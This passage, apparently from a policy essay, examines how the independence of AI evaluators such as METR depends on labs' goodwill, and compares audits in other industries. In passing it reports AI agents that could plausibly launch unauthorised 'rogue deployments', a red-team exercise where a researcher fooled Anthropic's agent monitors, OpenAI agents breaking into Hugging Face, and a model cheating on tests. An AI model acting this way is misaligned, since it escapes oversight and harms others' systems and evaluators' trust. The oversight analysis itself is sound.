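The first item on the list matters because METR relied on OpenAI's answers to the checklist, and readers couldn't see all of their wording. The checklist was a set of questions for OpenAI, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). A lawyer can word an assurance so that it covers less than it seems to, and readers would need the exact text to check for that.

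METR defends this kind of review in the Sol report because it thinks labs should be able to share technical details in confidence and may reasonably check a report for accidental leaks. METR and OpenAI informally agreed that the review was for confidentiality, not for approving conclusions about safety. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, and it may freely publish any part that depends only on information now public. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

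There is no reason to doubt METR's account of the edits, but it covers only what happened after OpenAI saw the draft. People who know that a lawyer will read their report may write more cautiously from the start, leaving the lawyer with nothing to change. An approval right can therefore affect a report even if the lab never uses it.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is the best evidence that dependence on goodwill needn't have much effect. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. METR still published a critical review in May 2026, and Anthropic redacted nothing.

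Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

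METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field of research. Anthropic therefore had to tolerate criticism of its argument, but not a finding that its model was dangerous, so the case doesn't show what a lab would do with a veto if an evaluator reached that finding.

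METR also handled the corrections well. It showed Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, which gave Anthropic time to plan changes. A lab with that notice could quietly fix its mistake and leave the evaluator with nothing to criticise. METR avoided this by publishing two reviews, one of Anthropic's original report and one that took the expected changes into account. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first.

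Throughout the process, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report. This made the veto harder to use, because people who knew about the review would have asked why it never appeared.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR's most ambitious exercise of this kind covered four labs at once, and none of them had a veto. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps. METR wanted to know whether they could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

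Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. The labs also shared a wide range of non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR then wrote a private report for each lab. The labs approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public report, which METR wrote and published in May. METR's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), describes the process as more independent than its earlier work with labs, though not designed to provide robust accountability.

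A lab could withdraw silently at any point until it approved some of its non-public information for the report. It could also require METR to redact or anonymize that information. METR promised to flag a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Labs removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't flag those redactions.

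METR sent the labs a draft one week before the planned publication date. It told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval, and made only minor edits to correct errors or add information. The week seems harmless and probably useful, since a lab is more likely than anyone else to spot a factual mistake about itself. It would be more concerning if the labs could have delayed publication until they were satisfied.

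The terms of METR's reports over this period differed as follows.

| Report | What the lab could do | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the report before publication | METR redacted some material, with no effect on its conclusions by its own account |
| Review of Anthropic's Risk Report, May 2026 | Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the review | Anthropic redacted nothing |
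| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Labs could redact or anonymise their information, or withdraw silently before approving any of it, but had no veto | Labs removed some supporting details |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the report | METR changed no conclusions in response |

A month after METR published an industry-wide report that no lab could veto, it again needed OpenAI's approval to publish a report on a single model. METR has said it wants to end general vetoes and limit labs' reviews to redactions.

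### How silent withdrawal can bias a report

Silent withdrawal matters most because a lab could read METR's private report about itself before deciding whether to stay. Labs with bad results would then have the strongest reason to leave.

Suppose that ten labs join and four of them turn out to have poor monitoring. If two of those four leave, the public report covers eight labs, and only two of them (25%) have poor monitoring. If three leave, it's one in seven, or 14%. The true figure is still 40%, and every sentence in the report may be accurate. In general, if a share *q* of labs have bad results, a share *w* of those leave, and everyone else stays, then the report will show

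share of bad results = q(1 − w) / (1 − qw)

Real exercises have fewer labs, so a single departure can hide the whole problem. If five labs join and the only one with poor monitoring leaves, the report will show no poor monitoring.

xAI has given METR access in the past but isn't on the list of four participants. METR may not have asked, or xAI may have refused, or joined and then withdrawn. Readers can't tell from the list which of these happened, so xAI's absence isn't evidence against the company.

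The bias doesn't affect all of METR's findings equally. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. A missing lab can't undermine that finding, which only has to be true of the labs that stayed. More reassuringly, METR also concluded that agents didn't have the means to make such deployments highly robust against efforts to stop them. That finding applies to the labs METR assessed, and extending it to the whole industry means assuming that no absent lab was worse.

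The option to withdraw silently can also influence a report even if no lab uses it. METR had no established way of running this kind of exercise and needed the labs to stay until the end. METR knows that a lab can leave, so a lab that dislikes a sentence doesn't have to threaten to do so.

METR could reduce the bias by announcing the participants at the start, as Anthropic in effect let it do for the Risk Report review, so that outsiders would notice if a lab left. It could also make labs commit before they read their private reports. A lab that knows its own weaknesses might still leave early, but it couldn't wait to see whether METR had found them. Either change might deter some labs from joining. For a first attempt, METR may have been right to accept a worse process so that four labs would take part, but that trade-off becomes harder to justify each time the exercise is repeated.

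### What METR held back

METR acknowledges that its reliance on good working relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report. It gives the silent exit as an example of how this reliance affected the design. The reliance also affected smaller decisions. For example, METR set a relatively high bar for pushing back on redactions.

It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims about side issues is ordinary good practice, but it's harmless only if the evaluator treats flattering claims the same way. An evaluator who cuts weak criticism but keeps weak praise will end up with a report that favours the labs, even if each cut was justified.

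METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the labs on capabilities or safety. One good reason for this, apart from tact, is that a ranking would penalise labs for candour. The labs may not have been equally forthcoming, and a lab that reports more of its own incidents can look worse than one that catches fewer or keeps them to itself. But customers, employees and governments choose between particular companies. If one lab had much worse monitoring than the others, an industry-wide report with anonymous details would spread the blame over all four, and that lab would be under little pressure to improve.

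METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this, for reasons it gives in its summary. No lab had the right to approve the report. METR states that the labs redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It also used evidence beyond what the labs told it, including its own tests of internal and public models and other published research.

These are good reasons to believe the main findings. Another is that an evaluator trying to please four companies would be unlikely to announce that their agents could plausibly go rogue on a small scale. Readers have less reason to trust the report's omissions, because they have only METR's judgement that the missing material didn't matter. METR seems to recognise this, since it wants clearer standards in future assessments for what labs must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

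### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on individual employees who answer their questions, find documents and argue for them inside the company. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed that those employees may be taking a risk.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had fired three people, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

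Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation into how its agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, had worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints an 8 October post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

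Balesni gave a similar account, writing that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

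Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said many OpenAI researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations, and the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI also told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (published by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's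 commitment to safety*, 2026).

If the misconduct "went beyond" work with an evaluator, OpenAI apparently did object to something in that work. The two sides disagree about whether that conduct broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissal. Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI hasn't said what information was involved or who received it. A lab does need to be able to dismiss people who leak, because otherwise it would have good reason to tell evaluators less.

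The dismissals can discourage cooperation even if OpenAI was right. Employees know that OpenAI fired a colleague whose job was to talk to METR, and that he says the company never told him what he did wrong. Employees who don't know what is forbidden will avoid anything that might be, and may pass on fewer documents or refer every question to the legal team. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. An evaluator may also ask fewer awkward questions if the answers could get a helpful contact into trouble.

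METR declined to comment to NPR. It may not have known enough, it may have been bound by confidentiality, or it may not have wanted to upset OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell which, just as they can't tell why it has been silent about access.

The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi considers such rules a key early test, because OpenAI would have said it supported the letter's requests whether or not it did. That seems right. Written rules would protect employees who follow them, but would also make it easier for OpenAI to show that someone had broken them.

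### What cooperation gets

The case for restraint is that confrontation would have produced less evidence, and much of what METR has learned supports this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes private incident reports from the labs and information about the architecture of their models. The architecture information was crucial to the finding that each lab's most capable model couldn't do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it out, which makes it more likely that monitoring the text will catch a problem. A hostile outsider couldn't have established this limitation by prompting the models.

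A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitoring of AI agents. The researcher played a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. In the same test, monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Without Anthropic's consent, this work would have been an attack on its systems. An Anthropic employee had proposed the collaboration.

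Public pressure can achieve other things, such as the change to Fable 5's hidden safeguard, but that change only made the block visible.

METR has not obviously lost invitations by criticising labs, either. After the critical review in May, Anthropic gave METR access to Opus 5.5 and later to sensitive internal data, and the two organisations reached a further agreement in October. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face hack only weeks after METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. These cases are evidence against the idea that labs drop an evaluator as soon as it publishes something unwelcome.

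They are a small and favourable sample, though. METR is the best-known evaluator in its field, and a lab that dropped it would have to explain why. A lesser-known group might not hear back. Labs also needed outside evaluators more after the Hugging Face hack. One reader commented under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in February. By the autumn, when Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly promised to let embedded evaluators in, METR had more bargaining power.

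The benefits of cooperation also don't justify every concession made to get it. A lab that shares its architecture and incident reports with an evaluator needs some protection against leaks, but that doesn't require control over the conclusions. All four labs took part in the Frontier Risk Report without a veto, which suggests that METR could have asked for these terms sooner. The labs may have agreed only because they could leave silently, in which case METR had replaced one kind of lab control with another.

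METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026. If it announces the participants at the start and the same labs still join, then it didn't need to let labs withdraw silently in the earlier exercise.

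## Evidence from auditors and researchers in other industries

METR's dealings with a few labs are a small sample, and nobody can rerun them under different terms. Other industries have much more experience with inspectors whom the inspected company chooses, pays or lets in. In one industry, economists changed the terms for half the companies and compared the two groups.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

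In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state, ordered its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

As safeguards, the scheme limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the regulators, auditors and plants interviewed for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors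 were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half for a new scheme in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. The new scheme had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
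- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old scheme, without warning the auditors there. The table gives rounded figures based on the study's estimates for all pollutants.

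| | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports therefore fell by about 80%. Auditors under the old scheme had tended to choose plausible numbers. They reported that 73% of plants had particle levels in boiler smoke between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the repeat checks found only 19% of plants in that range.

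Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new scheme, where a plant could no longer choose or dismiss its auditor. This difference makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest firms.

Plants also polluted less, though the evidence for this is weaker. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than at plants in the old one. Most of the drop was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old scheme. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. The regulator reserved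 its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why those plants cleaned up most.

The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers think the parts depended on one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could secretly pay its auditor for a better report. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with some checks. There is therefore no good reason to expect central payment alone to cut false reports by 80%.

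### Research on Meta's platforms

The law required plants in Gujarat to be audited, so auditors didn't have to persuade them to take part. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study filed no report each year. Social media researchers can often find their own funding, but they depend on the company for data.

For the 2020 US election, Meta let a team of academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes* says the academics secured the right to publish whatever they found without interference. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company.

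The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In some of the experiments, participants stopped using the platforms or saw posts in chronological order instead of the order an algorithm chose. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, the algorithms strongly affected what people saw, but changing them didn't shift participants' political attitudes.

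Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, watched the project as an independent observer. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but wrote that the academics had "independence by permission" and that the project shouldn't be a model for others.

He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also wouldn't let them invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation. The academics never held the raw data on individual users, but they could check the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.

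One team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. METR faces the same problem when it sends a lab a questionnaire, because even honest answers cover only what METR thought to ask.

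Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments they expected to show the smallest effects. The academics had good reason to agree, because these were also the quickest to analyse. But the early headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, promoted a similar reading. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that the academics disagreed with it. They had at least persuaded Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers.

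In a later dispute over the news feed itself, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that while the experiments were running, around the election, Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to reduce misinformation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that unreliable sources normally make up 10% of the algorithmic feed and 8% of a chronological one, and that the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share to 6%. An experiment run during the emergency would suggest that the algorithm reduces people's exposure to misinformation, when it normally increases it.

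Meta had discussed some of its emergency measures publicly, whereas the safeguard on Fable 5 was hidden. But in both cases the company could change its product while outsiders were measuring it, and a right to publish doesn't protect a study against that.

Researchers who collect data without a company's cooperation can still lose access. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to the company's own advert data. Facebook said the extension broke its rules and threatened users' privacy, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. An official at the agency replied that the settlement didn't prevent Facebook from making an exception for good-faith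 research. An AI evaluator who tests a public model through an ordinary account takes a similar risk, since the lab can close the account.

Companies have also withdrawn access from everyone at once. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, the following year. Researchers who had been careful to stay on good terms with the companies lost these tools along with everyone else. This weakens the case for evaluators to keep quiet to protect their access, because a lab may end it for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

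### A legal right to platform data

The European Union has tried to give researchers a right to data, so that access doesn't depend on a company's permission. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers apply directly to the company for public data and to a national regulator for internal data. The regulator checks their independence, funding, data security and reasons for needing the data. If it approves the application, it sends the company a formal request on their behalf.

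The company can still resist. A legal analysis published by Mondaq lists appeals, requests for amendments and mediation among the possible next steps. But a company that ignores the law can face action by the European Commission, which has already fined X, formerly Twitter, while enforcing the rules on public data. Academics had little recourse when Twitter ended free access in 2023.

Access to internal data has been much slower. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven criteria. Their team even failed to prove its members were researchers, despite their full-time university jobs, because their documents weren't in a language the regulator accepted.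 In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) mostly blame themselves for treating the application like a bid for research funding, when it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security staff.

Other researchers hadn't got further. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In a September lecture, the researcher Katrin Weller said regulators had yet to approve any request for internal data, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). The Act had moved the decision from the companies to public authorities, but almost a year after the portal opened, researchers hadn't received any internal data through it.

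Approval won't solve every problem either. Researchers must request specific data without knowing what a company holds. Companies must publish catalogues to help, but Weller found them superficial so far. The companies also produce the data themselves. At a November conference, a Commission official acknowledged that researchers would need to check it against other sources, such as court documents and advert registers, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*.

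Public authorities can do better when they demand information themselves. On 30 October 2026, a British court rejected challenges by Meta, X and TikTok to information demands from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that the companies complained of heavy compliance costs, but the court wanted evidence of the extra burden that the demands themselves created. In the July 2026 dispute over AI evaluators, nobody had figures for what further requests would cost a lab, but a lab under a legal duty might have to produce them.

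Article 40 now applies to one major AI product. Legit.ng's *EU Officially Designates ChatGPT, Two Others, Sets Date and Gives 9 Conditions* reports that the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web, and has given OpenAI four months to meet the additional obligations. Academics may eventually get internal data on how ChatGPT affects elections or children. But Article 40 is about data on a service's risks in the EU, so it would be hard to use it to get a safeguard-minimised model, especially before release.

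The process can also be too slow. Goanta and Iamnitchi waited 114 days to be refused, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days. A similar procedure could work for studying how a lab monitors its agents over several years, but it would be nearly useless for testing a model before launch.

### Lessons for AI evaluation

The Gujarat experiment is most relevant to evaluators that labs pay, such as Accenture under its arrangement with Anthropic. Such an evaluator could write a lenient report without being unusually dishonest, since the same audit firms in Gujarat reported more truthfully when their terms changed.

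Auditors do sometimes give bad reports to the companies that pay them, though. The Digital Services Act makes large platforms pay for their own yearly audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rated the platform non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But Pornhub had openly refused to introduce site-wide age verification, so anyone could have spotted a false report. Tests of unreleased AI models are more like the Gujarat audits, where hardly anyone would have known a plant's true readings.

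METR takes no payment from labs for its assessments, but it still needs their access, much as the academics who took no money from Meta still needed its data. A lab can even use access like a fee, rewarding an evaluator it likes with an earlier snapshot, more time or better information, all of which help the evaluator produce better work and attract donors. There is no evidence of such a bargain in METR's case, but refusing money doesn't rule one out.

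It would be worth copying repeat checks, in which a second evaluator reruns a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model. These checks would also need the lab's consent unless the model was already public, because the lab would have to keep that version available and give the second evaluator access.

Repeat checks would also be harder to interpret in AI evaluation. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same methods as the auditors, but two honest AI evaluators could disagree widely just by counting cheating differently, as METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Paying evaluators for agreement, as the Gujarat scheme did, might just encourage them to make the conventional choice. Repeat checks would be safer for simpler questions, such as whether the evaluator tested the version it named and whether the transcripts support the reported scores.

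Labs and evaluators could also appoint an observer like Wagner, who was able to describe what the academics asked for and what Meta refused, as well as what the academics published. METR has been candid about its concessions to labs, but an outsider with access to the negotiations could report which requests METR dropped and whether a lab had discouraged them. The observer would also depend on the lab's permission, though a lab would find it awkward to dismiss one after announcing the appointment.

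### The proposal for a pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be $9.5 million for a company that spent $19 billion and $50 million for one that spent $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund and set standards for assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

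The fund would fix the most obvious problem with direct payment, because an assessor could criticise one lab without losing income. A small group could afford to do so as easily as METR. The fund could also choose the assessor, as the researchers did in Gujarat, which would stop labs from picking a lenient one. Choosing at random would make the choice even harder for labs to influence, although there may be too few qualified groups for a real lottery.

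Checking the assessors' work was an important part of the Gujarat reform, but the proposal relies on it less. It mentions having a second person review decisions but doesn't set out a programme of repeat tests. Rotating assessors would not replace these checks. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and under those rules 29% of readings still falsely reported compliance. Rotation would also make an AI assessor leave a lab just as its knowledge of the lab's systems was becoming useful.

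Access is the bigger gap. Koivula and Tlaie say assessors must have enough of it, and suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis to protect the labs' secrets. These measures might make a lab more willing to grant access, but they don't oblige it to. The fund's right to choose an assessor means little if the lab can refuse to let that assessor in.

The fund could deal with this by making access a condition of membership. Otherwise, a lab could pay its full contribution and still give an assessor it disliked only four days with an early snapshot. Each lab would agree to accept any qualified assessor the fund sent and to give them a stated minimum of time, information and model versions. The fund would publish any refusal. Membership would be voluntary, so labs might decline to join. But a lab that left would be publicly rejecting the whole arrangement, which is harder to explain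 than failing to renew one evaluator's access.

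## What the 2026 contracts give evaluators

A pooled fund would need several labs to accept the same terms. In July 2026, Nardo looked for changes that one lab or a few outside groups could make without waiting for the rest, and listed ten ways for outsiders to get and keep better access to models. Nardo's first choice, lobbying lab employees, still relies on goodwill. Nardo admitted that any commitments won this way probably wouldn't be binding and that management might mislead sympathetic employees. Some of the other ideas would put access in writing or give outsiders something to trade for it.

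### Nardo's proposals

Nardo suggested that each lab write a policy on outsiders' access and preferably publish it. The lab could change the policy at any time, but not silently, so outsiders would see when access got worse. A policy would also save time. Labs negotiate each case separately, which Nardo expected to become too slow once AI was progressing so fast that a delay of a few months mattered. But a lab has to be able to defend its policy, so it might adopt a worse one than it would have followed otherwise. Nardo wants access for groups trying to make the future go well, and that criterion is hard to turn into a rule a lab can apply.

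Another idea was an organisation that would negotiate with the labs for many outside groups. It would know each lab's rules and whom to call, and could hire a security consultancy for a client whose systems weren't secure enough. Nardo thought this might be excessive for now, and noted that evaluators' staff already have personal contacts at the labs.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom METR now lists among its technical staff, proposed that labs take in "pseudo-employees", outsiders who would own no shares in the company but could get a company laptop, a desk, and access to its internal chat system and models. Nardo compared them to regulators who work full-time in a bank's head office, and expected strict non-disclosure agreements, a low limit on their number, and probably no more than one lab per person.

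Outsiders could also buy a data centre and rent it only to labs that shared their best internal models with them. Nardo thought this would hold up better than anything else on the list, presumably because a lab that broke the deal would lose the computing power. But it might cost a billion dollars, and it wouldn't help if regulation stopped the lab from sharing the model.

These ideas differ in how well they would address the lab's reason for keeping access quiet, which was that the next organisation would demand the same treatment. A published policy does this most directly, because the lab can point to its criteria. Trading access for compute is cruder. The lab could tell anyone who complained to offer compute too, which would end most complaints but shut out small evaluators. A shared negotiator would save the lab from dealing with each evaluator separately, but it would know what each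 client had received and could use every deal as a precedent, so a lab might want more secrecy from the negotiator's clients.

Greenblatt's idea doesn't remove a lab's motive to keep access quiet, since a lab that gives one group desks can expect others to ask for them. Nardo also listed a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, that the public must be able to use a model whenever any employee can. Evaluators would then have no special model access to hide, although they could still have special access to documents. Nardo thought this proposal much less achievable and worried that it would increase misuse.

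### The investigation of the Hugging Face hack

Outsiders got a temporary version of Greenblatt's arrangement the same summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 28 July METR published an outline of how independent researchers could investigate such an incident, including the access they might need and how they should share the results. METR and Redwood Research then investigated this one and published their report on 26 August.

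The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report from October, describes the terms. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The work took six days over three visits because the researchers found gaps in the data and told OpenAI about them. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The report does not suggest that OpenAI withheld the transcripts on purpose, and OpenAI let the researchers return. But if they had kept to the original plan, they would have left with the incomplete set. A written list of the records OpenAI had to provide, agreed before the first visit, would have helped both sides spot what was missing.

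OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. It also commented on the draft, and METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Reuters mentions the redactions and feedback but doesn't say whether OpenAI had the right to reject the whole text.

The edits went further than in METR's earlier reports on OpenAI's models, because this time METR acknowledged changing the tone. METR and Redwood also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. No contract required them to consider this, and a stronger right to publish wouldn't have removed the worry, because labs could still choose not to invite anyone next time.

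### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". It also proposed that labs and assessors agree on scope and access before testing starts and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would decide the findings, while labs would protect sensitive information.

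Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which will test models and their safeguards. Embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, talk to employees, and report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

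Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no agreement on how to fund them.

That month, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter: independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The White House accord that the labs signed at the end of September also promised independent evaluation but did not describe how it should work.

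### What the labs asked for in private

On 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's promise, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to the two people who described the talks to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one lab would take its secrets to another. They discussed having lab employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at the same time.

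The companies' replies don't fully contradict this. Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe *all* its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the *full text* of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

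Reuters saw a contract with wording that AI labs already use for some evaluators. The wording can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent, and almost everything an embedded evaluator learns could count as confidential. Under such a contract, a lab could truthfully promise editorial independence and still control much of what readers learn by deciding which evidence appears. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

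The anonymous sources have an interest in the outcome and may be evaluators who wanted better terms. But one of them also said that Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October, and a source who only wanted to embarrass the company would have had little reason to add that.

METR published its own conditions on 14 October. According to a Reuters story on CNA, labs should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of the evaluator's access. Private interviews would be impossible if a lab employee watched the evaluators at work. Private interviews had also become more important because OpenAI had just fired a researcher who blamed his dismissal on his contact with METR. Timely publication stops a lab from delaying a report until the model is out of date. METR can't impose these conditions, but it can decline to work on worse terms,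 and other evaluators can now cite the conditions in their own negotiations.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the lab itself understand about the lab's systems.

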